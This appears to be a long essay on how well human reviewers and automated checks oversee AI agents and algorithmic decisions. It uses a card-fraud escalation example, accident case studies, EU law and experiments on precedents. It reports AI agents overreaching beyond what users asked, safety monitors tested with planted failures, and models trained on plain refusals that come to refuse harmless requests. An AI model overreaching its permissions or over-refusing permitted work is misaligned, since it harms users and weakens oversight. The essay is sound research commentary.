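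Anthropic published these results to justify its decision to make auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies to developers at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad approval had no consequences for them. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they did not know which behaviour was being tested.

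The experiment's published results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the harmful ones, so the catch rate alone is not enough to judge it. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The post describes switching to the classifier as "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

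Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

### Rules written in advance

Human review did better in a preregistered experiment from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

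| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed 10 actions to the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules that the participant wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who decided every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the necessary ones, a gap *d* of about 1.8 in the signal-detection formulas, so they were not rubber-stamping. They took only about eight seconds per action, which shows that a short review can be a real one when the screen describes the action in a plain sentence.

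The rules did worse mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants could set each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they usually approved. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. "Allow" and "never" rules settled 46 overreaching actions without a prompt and blocked 31 of them, although the people who chose "never" were probably more cautious to begin with.

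After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review, with a margin of error of 12 points. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap among those assigned at random was slightly larger. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so feeling in control is as poor a test as confidence.

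Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, but the results are compatible because the tasks differed. Yan's assistant overreached in seven of 18 actions, each described in everyday language. Anthropic's testers had to notice one technical command in a session that could run to dozens of prompts.

### Automating routine approval or asking better questions

Anthropic concludes that an automated check should replace routine approval. Others would keep human approval but improve the requests. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make consequential actions easier to review, show whether those actions are reversible, and stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Yan suggests a system could propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

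Asking reviewers less often looks like a weak remedy by itself. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. In Yan's experiment, participants blocked no more overreach when the model cut prompts from 18 to 10, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The wording of the approval request probably matters more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so a reviewer learns nothing more by reading the request more carefully.

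A company can also ask for approval before the work starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents in real time but put effort into planning with them. But many then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Approving a plan can't show whether the agent departed from it, so something still has to check the individual actions.

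The two approaches work well together. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and a classifier performs like the one in Anthropic's earlier post. It blocks about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless commands. A developer who reviews those 48 sees a dangerous command one time in six instead of one in 1,000, and so is less likely to start approving everything.

The card company already works this way, because its two checks settle most purchases and people review only the conflicts. Anthropic's experiment is a good reason not to ask agents about the 9,123 purchases that both checks permit, except for a random sample to find mistakes that the checks share. It is much weaker evidence about the 788 conflicts, where an agent can phone the customer and get information that neither check has. Anthropic also keeps people in some decisions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier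 blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How many seeded cases an audit needs

A company can measure its reviewers with the seeded cases it already uses to keep them alert. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend using new cases with independently confirmed answers and including clean ones, since an agent who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They also recommend testing reviewers with and without their automated aid. If an agent stops most seeded frauds when the model's verdict is hidden but few when it is visible, the agent is deferring to the model. If the agent does badly both times, the problem is skill or effort.

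Small audits give very uncertain results. Suppose an agent stops 16 of 20 seeded frauds, or 80%. The exact 95% interval for the agent's true detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. The lower limit is the rate *L* at which an agent would stop 16 or more out of 20 only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(20, *k*) *L*ᵏ (1 − *L*)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over *k* = 16 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20. The upper limit is the rate at which 16 or fewer would be equally unlikely.

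| Seeded frauds | Stopped | 95% interval | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 1 hour |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5 hours |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 10 hours |

The right audit size depends on the decision it informs. With the costs given earlier, reviewing rule-only conflicts is worthwhile only if the agent stops at least 61% of bad actions. An audit of 20 cases can't rule out a lower rate, but an audit of 50 with the same result can. Reviewing judgment-only conflicts is worthwhile at a rate of only 17%, so 20 cases are enough.

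Twenty cases are also enough to expose rubber-stamping. An agent who stops 80% of frauds would stop fewer than 10 of 20 less than once in 1,000 audits. Ranking careful agents takes many more cases, because reliably telling an agent who stops 80% from one who stops 60% requires about 80 seeded frauds each. If five agents share the 59 seeded cases that the company adds to every 10,000 actions, each needs about seven rounds of 10,000 actions to see 80.

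The choice of cases can matter more than their number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If a company seeds easier frauds this quarter than last, its agents will appear to improve, so it should keep the mix of difficulty constant. It should also vary the cases, because 20 near-copies of one gift-card fraud provide less information than 20 different frauds.

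Planting flaws only in the review queue does not show how many flaws never reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting them throughout the activity of a company's AI agents and counting those that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

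In the running example, the card company could plant 100 bad purchases in the whole stream. If the two checks make independent errors, both would block 72 of them and 26 would reach the agents. If the agents stop 80% of those, about 93 of the 100 would be stopped in total. If the checks share more blind spots, both would block 78 and only 14 would reach the agents, so the total would fall to about 89, although an audit of the queue alone would still give a catch rate of 80%. In both cases, only the planted purchases that reach the agents would take up their time.

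## Who is answerable for the decision

Audits can measure how well an agent reviews, but they don't settle who should answer for a bad purchase that gets through. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the obvious person to blame often had little control over what happened. Here that person is the agent, whose name is on the approval. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

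### Accidents blamed on operators

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored a recurring blockage and told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

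Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots and withdrew its protection against stalling. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but not yet on this plane.

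Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that each mistake followed from decisions by designers, managers and regulators who attracted much less attention. She chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. She also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish offers two explanations. Investigators had already traced the fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, and the technicians had no sign of a problem except patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast,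 knew something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it.

Escalation puts reviewers in the operators' position by design. The system sends an agent a warning that a purchase may be bad, so anyone who investigates later will find the warning and the name of the person who received it.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to Fox News (2023), Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not determine that she was in the car's path. The car neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The Volvo's built-in automatic braking would probably have prevented the collision,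 but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. A county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal liability (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completes probation, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

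Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. Her lawyers argued that she was looking at a messaging app that Uber provided for its staff, while the television programme *The Voice* was playing. Whichever she was looking at, she was not watching the road, and she could have braked if she had been. But Uber gave her no alert and asked her to stay vigilant over a car that usually drove itself, a task people are known to do badly. The prosecution held her to account for her lapse, but no criminal court examined Uber's decision to depend on her constant attention.

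### The remote agent in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case much closer to escalation. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

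Texas law does not allow a remote agent to waive the duty to stop. The agent was answering only a factual question from the software, but the wrong answer had the same effect as a waiver.

The question also combined two facts. "No" would have been the right answer if the vehicle was not a school bus, or if it was a school bus with its signals off, so we can't tell from the reply what the agent got wrong. Two separate questions and a "can't tell" option would have made a mistake easier to avoid and diagnose. The NTSB's account does not describe what images the agent had, how long the agent had to look at them, or whether the car's sensors had detected the stop arms. If they had, the software accepted a person's one-word answer over direct evidence when waiting would have done almost no harm.

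Two days after the NTSB published its account, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The headline was wrong, because the NTSB had called its information preliminary and was still investigating the probable cause. A Reuters report on the same account, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), named the robotaxis in its headline and mentioned the agent's answer only in the body. Both articles reported the answer correctly, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have blamed a person in the first case and the vehicles in the second.

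One agent's mistake cannot explain the wider pattern. Austin's school district recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars before the company recalled its software in December 2025, and Waymo acknowledged that a software issue contributed. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether that fix worked. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established the causes, and other remote agents may also have made mistakes. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions may not come until 2027.

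Waymo's managers, unlike the agent, could also have chosen to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The school district asked the company to do so, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo's defence is that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin had reportedly fallen from more than 10,000 a year. Comparing the two fairly requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, because human drivers make far more trips.

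### How people divide the blame

Awad and colleagues tested whether people blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and each could be a person or a machine. In the scenarios most relevant here, the main driver stayed on a course that killed a pedestrian and the second driver did not intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

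| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Shared control compared with a single driver | 382 | 17.5 points |
| A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| The crash presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| The newspaper version, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

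Participants blamed the human more in every experiment, but the gap was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. The margin of error there was about 1.7 points either way, so the bias is probably real but small among the general public. It would not by itself explain why prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber.

Participants also blamed the machine less when a person was monitoring it, which matters more to a company deciding whether to add a reviewer. They gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and killed the pedestrian, and 59.5 when it made the same mistake under supervision. A company can therefore reduce the blame it attracts by 16 points by adding a supervisor, even one who does not prevent the accident. That figure comes from an online sample, and the gap might shrink among the wider public, as the other gap did.

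When only one driver made a mistake, that driver took most of the blame, whether human or machine. The Austin case looks like a mistake by one driver to someone who reads that the car stopped and the agent then gave a wrong answer. The experiment's scenarios had no equivalent of a badly worded question, so they can't show whether readers would blame the agent less if they knew what the software had asked.

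Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver primarily. Awad and colleagues worry that juries that react the same way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars, and suggest that regulators set the standards instead. They compare the problem with American car safety before the 1960s, when courts treated injuries as the driver's fault and manufacturers had little reason to build cars that protected people in a crash.

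### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between two parties. Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum, criminal justice and credit scoring. The Act exempts fraud detection, so the card company's checks would probably fall outside these duties.

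Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the legislative history to explain why it is the only one. They criticize the rule for placing the duty to create awareness on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where managers set the caseload. They also consider the duty hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They propose that the technical standards that detail the Act's requirements refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

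Awareness is a modest goal, since Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers kept missing rare targets despite a warning. A provider could meet the duty with a training slide that doesn't change anyone's decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

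Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the right covers only fully automated decisions, companies have a reason to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

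The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The score can therefore effectively determine the outcome even when a lender's employee approves each refusal.

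The judgment sets no rate of agreement with the machine above which human review becomes a formality. Such a threshold would not work well, because a perfect reviewer and a rubber-stamper can agree with the machine almost equally often. A court would learn more from what the reviewer can check, how long each case takes, and whether the reviewer stops frauds planted as tests.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

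*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. It surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Because the policies assume that they can, they also lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. For example, a public agency that might have had to abandon a bad risk score can keep it by adding a caseworker to review the scores.

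Research on blame has found that people blame a machine less when a person is monitoring it, which supports part of this argument. The card company example also supports part of it, because a reviewer who approves everything costs the company more than having no reviewer but makes it look more responsible on paper.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

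Human oversight sometimes works. The child-welfare workers who overrode miscalculated risk scores had access to the correct records and the authority to disagree. Their example is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't justify policies that require a human reviewer without requiring those conditions. It fits Green's proposal well, because an agency could present such evidence when it asks for approval.

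A stronger reply is that institutional review cannot do everything a reviewer does. People at a public hearing held before an agency adopts an algorithm will not notice that one family's history is wrong. Someone has to be able to hear that family and change the result, even if that person catches only some of the algorithm's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier also propose keeping and improving the legal duty of oversight. The replies are compatible with Green's argument if a company or agency has to prove that its reviewers make a difference, and can't cite them as a safeguard unless it does.

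Green's plan also depends on democratic approval, which a private card company doesn't have. The nearest substitutes are a regulator, an outside auditor, or a board that must approve the system after seeing its error rates.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

A company can avoid creating moral crumple zones, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over, by deciding in advance who answers for each kind of failure. The person responsible should be the one who could have prevented the failure.

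| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Both checks permitted a fraud, so no agent saw it | The managers in charge of the rules and the model |
| The time limit ran out and the system refused an honest customer unread | The manager who set the staffing level and the default verdict |
| An agent approved a fraud because the file left out an earlier dispute | The team that designed the file |
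| An agent with 46 seconds per case approved a fraud without phoning the customer | The manager who set the target |
| An agent with the facts, the time and the authority approved a fraud without reading the file | The agent |

The agent answers for the last failure only if five conditions hold.

The reviewer needs the relevant facts and needs to know which ones are missing. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked both. Remote driving agents also need the information promptly. A report by Senator Edward Markey, described in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, found that the delay between vehicle and agent varied widely across companies, and that each company set its own threshold for a dangerous delay.

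Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). A company that sets that schedule cannot fairly blame an agent for keeping to it.

Markey's report found that a substantial share of Waymo's remote agents had no US driving licence and that Waymo was the only company using agents overseas. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain that mistake. But an agent who has never driven on American roads may not know that traffic in both directions has to stop for a school bus on an undivided road. All the companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the agents are wrong.

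An agent must be able to refuse the purchase, ask for more facts or pass the case on. Agents should also be able to challenge the system itself. If an agent sees the same mistake ten times in a morning, someone with the power to suspend the rule or the model should have to respond, and should record the reason if they decide to keep using it.

**No penalty for refusing.** An agent can have the authority to refuse and still be afraid to use it. Suppose refusing an honest customer causes the agent trouble *a*, approving a fraud causes trouble *b*, and the purchase has probability *p* of being fraudulent. An agent trying to avoid trouble refuses when

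*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A wrongful refusal costs the company 5 and a missed fraud costs it 100, so the agent should refuse a purchase when the risk of fraud is above 4.8%. But angry customers complain about a refusal at once, while a fraud may surface weeks later, and the agent can point out that the model also approved the purchase. If both mistakes bring the agent equal trouble, the agent will refuse only when the risk is above 50%, and so will approve a purchase with a 40% chance of being fraudulent.

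The company can correct this by judging agents on planted cases, including honest ones, and on what they checked before deciding. An agent who phones the customer, can't confirm their identity and refuses the purchase has done the job properly, even if it turns out to be honest.

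## Turning decided cases into precedents, new rules and training data

An agent's decision about one purchase can also affect later ones. Suppose the agent in the tyre-shop case phones the customer, confirms his identity and allows the payment, although the distance rule forbids it. The company can then save the case as a *precedent* for an agent or a program to consult in similar cases, amend the distance rule, or add the case to the data on which it next trains its learned judgment.

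| Use of the decision | How far it reaches | How soon it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Cases that an agent or a program considers similar | As soon as the agent saves it | Mark it as overruled and find the later decisions that relied on it |
| Amended rule | Every case that meets the new condition | The day the company publishes it | Restore the old wording and check what the new one let through |
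| Training example | Any case that the model treats as similar, which nobody can list in advance | After the next training run | Retrain without it, or go back to an earlier version of the model |

A precedent leaves the next decision open, because the agent who reads it may find that the new case differs. An amended rule settles later cases without further review, as the moral judge's answers do for Dargasz's robot. OpenAI's revised referral threshold is such an amendment. A single training example among thousands usually changes nothing, but a batch of them can change the model's answers to cases nobody had in mind.

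### Adding an exception at the point of failure

*Ripple-down rules* are a way of amending rules one case at a time while the system is in use. Paul Compton and R. Jansen explained the reasoning behind them in a 1990 paper. The main requirement, according to *Paul Compton's home page*, is that a correction must not damage what the system already gets right. An early system of this kind, which interpreted pathology reports, grew to about 2,000 rules in clinical use.

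The rules form a tree. Each case starts at the top and moves down through the rules whose conditions it meets, and the last rule it satisfies gives the verdict, according to a paper in *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*. An expert who disagrees with a verdict adds a new rule directly beneath the one that gave it. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a disaster-rescue system that starts with a single rule, "do nothing", and gains an exception for people who are buried.

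The card company could start with rule 0, which permits everything, and rule 1, the distance rule. Three cases then add three more rules.

1. The tyre customer meets rule 1, so the tree forbids his payment. The agent allows it and names the fact that made the difference, which is that he has made the same drive before. That fact becomes rule 2.
2. A thief takes the card of another regular traveller and buys $900 of gift cards in the town she visits every summer. Rule 2 permits the purchase, but the learned judgment forbids it. The agent phones the customer, finds her at home and adds rule 3.
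3. A wedding guest who has never made the trip pays for a hotel 2,000 miles away. Rule 1 applies and rule 2 doesn't, so the tree forbids the payment. The agent sees that the card paid for a flight there last month and adds rule 4.

The tree now looks like this:

- Rule 0: permit the purchase.
  - Rule 1: except that if it is more than 1,000 miles from home with no purchase along the way, forbid it.
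    - Rule 2: except that if the customer has made the same journey before, permit it.
      - Rule 3: except that if the purchase is gift cards, forbid it.
    - Rule 4: if rule 2 does not apply but the card recently paid for a ticket there, permit it.

Rule 3 can change the verdict only on purchases that used to fall under rule 2, so the company has to recheck only those before adding it. The drawback is that the system doesn't check rule 3 on purchases in other branches. If a thief buys gift cards with the wedding guest's card, the purchase goes down the other branch and rule 4 permits it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a system that tries to fix this by also checking rules in branches that the case never reached. If one of them might apply, the system warns that the verdict could be wrong. The card company could escalate the cases that trigger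 a warning.

Which payments an exception permits depends on which fact the agent bases it on. The tyre customer's payment was also a chip payment, so "permit it if the terminal read the chip" would have fitted his case equally well, but it would also have exempted thieves who use stolen cards in shops. The agent should therefore give a reason for the condition, and a colleague should try to think of a fraud that meets it.

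The method can also correct a learned model without retraining it. Compton describes systems that use the model's answer unless a ripple-down rule gives a different one. The card company could use such a rule to stop a new type of fraud the same day and retrain the model later.

### Building a library of cases

Some researchers want to guide AI systems with decided cases as well as general principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), they argue that people can often agree on what to do in a particular case even when they cannot agree on a broader principle or what it means. In the case of the gambler who asked his card company to block betting payments, a group might agree to keep the block in place at two in the morning without agreeing on a general rule for when a company may overrule its customers.

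Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose four steps for building such a library, and tried them on requests for legal advice:

1. They collected 33 starting cases, many of them from an online forum.
2. They asked 20 legal experts, in small workshops, which facts affected whether an AI system's response would be appropriate. For a question about a mobile game that sells user data, the experts asked whether any players were children and where the game operated.
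3. A language model wrote variations of each case by changing one of those facts at a time.
4. Members of the public rate five possible responses, from refusing to giving specific legal facts, and correct variations that make no sense.

The card company could use the third step to find out how far a precedent should reach. It could vary the amount, the type of shop or the number of earlier trips in the tyre case, and ask agents at which point they would refuse.

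Feng and colleagues also explain that a case makes a weak precedent if it leaves out a detail the answer depends on, or if it concerns a question on which people hold no firm view. When a new request has no close match in the library, they would add it as a new case. The library stays outside the model, so an organisation can correct an entry without retraining. The paper describes how to build the library but does not test whether it improves an AI system's answers.

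### How precedents move a language model

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past cases affect a model's decisions. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 65 borderline requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, such as the Steam game shop's refund rules. With each request, they showed the model three past cases that were near-copies of it, with a few facts changed so that the rules supported either approval or denial. They also changed the decisions recorded for those cases. The table shows how often the model approved the new request.

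| Decision recorded on the past cases | Their facts supported approval | Their facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 percentage points on average. Making the facts of those cases more favorable to the customer lowered approvals, possibly because a customer who played a game for three hours looks worse next to three customers who stayed within the two-hour limit.

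Accurate precedents can backfire. The model approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, but only 44.1% when each request came with three nearly identical past cases that had been correctly approved. Approvals fell about as much on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so the drop did not just correct mistaken approvals.

The recorded decisions mattered much less, by about 9 points, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The experiment tested models on borderline requests, so human agents may respond differently. A company that shows precedents to a model should measure approvals with and without them before assuming they make its decisions more consistent.

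### What a model learns from examples

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on 500 harmful requests in several ways. When every example was a plain refusal, the models became safer but also refused many harmless requests, because the training had unintentionally taught them to refuse in general.

Training on worked reasoning did less damage. In one version, the reasoning was based on a detailed list of safety rules, and in another on a short instruction and a few illustrative cases. The version with cases did better on both safety and helpfulness. For example, one type of attack drew harmful answers from the smaller Llama model 30% of the time after training with cases, and 38% after training with detailed rules. On the other model, the difference was about one point. The models wrote the reasoning themselves, so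 the study does not show what training on human reviewers' reasons would do. But it is some evidence that a company should store an agent's reason for refusing a purchase along with the refusal.

### Finding the fault before fixing it

A correction made in the wrong place can cause new errors, so the company should find out what went wrong before choosing how to use a decision. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) makes this easier by separating a company's rules from the facts needed to apply them. To check confidentiality agreements against one company's policy, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each contract, such as whether it requires written information to carry a confidentiality mark. A fixed logical formula then turns the answers into a verdict.

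Malik and colleagues describe three disagreements with lawyers, each of which needed a different repair.

- *Extraction.* One question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", which added a time limit that the policy did not contain. The lawyers changed the question and left the rule alone.
- *Logic.* In another rule, the answers were right but the formula combined them too broadly. The team simplified the formula and tested it on several differently worded clauses, and not only on the one in dispute.
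- *Interpretation.* A third rule fired correctly, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that particular contract. They recorded an exception for that contract and did not change the rule, since a narrower rule might miss real problems in later contracts.

The tyre case could have any of these causes. If the customer bought petrol on the way and the system recorded the oil company's head office as the location, the record needs correcting. If he drives there every summer, the rule is too broad and needs an exception. If he is moving house and will make the trip only once, the agent should waive the rule for him without changing it. Correcting the record is the only one of these repairs available for the sanctions rule, which nobody may waive.

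PolicyGuard agreed with the company's lawyers on 93.4% of 475 decisions, against 75.8% for the same language model working directly from the policy and the contract. The gain is smaller than it looks, because always answering "compliant" would have scored 86.5%, though it would have missed every violation. The tests covered five contracts and one company's policy. Malik and colleagues present the three repairs as examples and do not measure how much such repairs improve the system. PolicyGuard's automatic tests check only that each rule catches a violation, so a rule that is too broad may go unnoticed until a lawyer objects.

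### Letting a decision replace later reviews

A company that has approved a hundred similar purchases may want to stop reviewing them. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) set strict conditions for this in *Guarded Commits*. In their design, every approval goes into a permanent log with the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the policy in force. Only one component can carry out an irreversible action, such as publishing an article, and it first checks the log for a valid approval.

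A past decision can stand in for a new review only if the policy version is the same, the relevant facts match exactly, and the earlier reviewer had enough authority for the new case. A general rule for skipping reviews has to declare four things in advance:

- which cases it covers,
- what automatic checks it relies on,
- which kinds of failure those checks would miss,
- how to reverse it.

A rule needs more than a long record of agreement with the reviewers. For regular travellers, the card company might cover chip payments under $700 by customers with two undisputed trips, and check the chip and the trip history. It would have to acknowledge that neither check can detect a thief who stole the card from a traveller. If the rule failed, the company couldn't recover the money from a tyre shop, so it would suspend the rule at once and phone every customer whose payment the rule had let through.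 Until then, the $700 limit would cap what the company could lose on each payment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions to estimate the effect of reusing earlier ones. In code review, exact matches were so rare that reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. In a set of machine-translated Wikipedia articles, it would have avoided 16.8%, but in about a third of those cases the original reviewer's decision differed from the reused one. Matching cases by source text and language pair evidently left out some of what mattered to the reviewers.

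The researchers then added a rule that skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terms and structure. Human reviewers had decided differently in about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped, in some cases smoothing awkward sentences that the checks could not detect. Disagreement with a past reviewer does not prove a mistake, and the researchers have not tried the design in live use. But because the log recorded which rule had skipped each review, they could trace the extra disagreement to that rule.

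### Learning only from escalated cases

Agents decide only the conflicts, so their decisions are not representative of the whole stream. In the running example, the distance rule and the company's other rules together forbid 575 of the 10,000 purchases.

| Purchases that the rules forbid | Number | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, because the learned judgment permits them | 488 | 8 | 1.6% |
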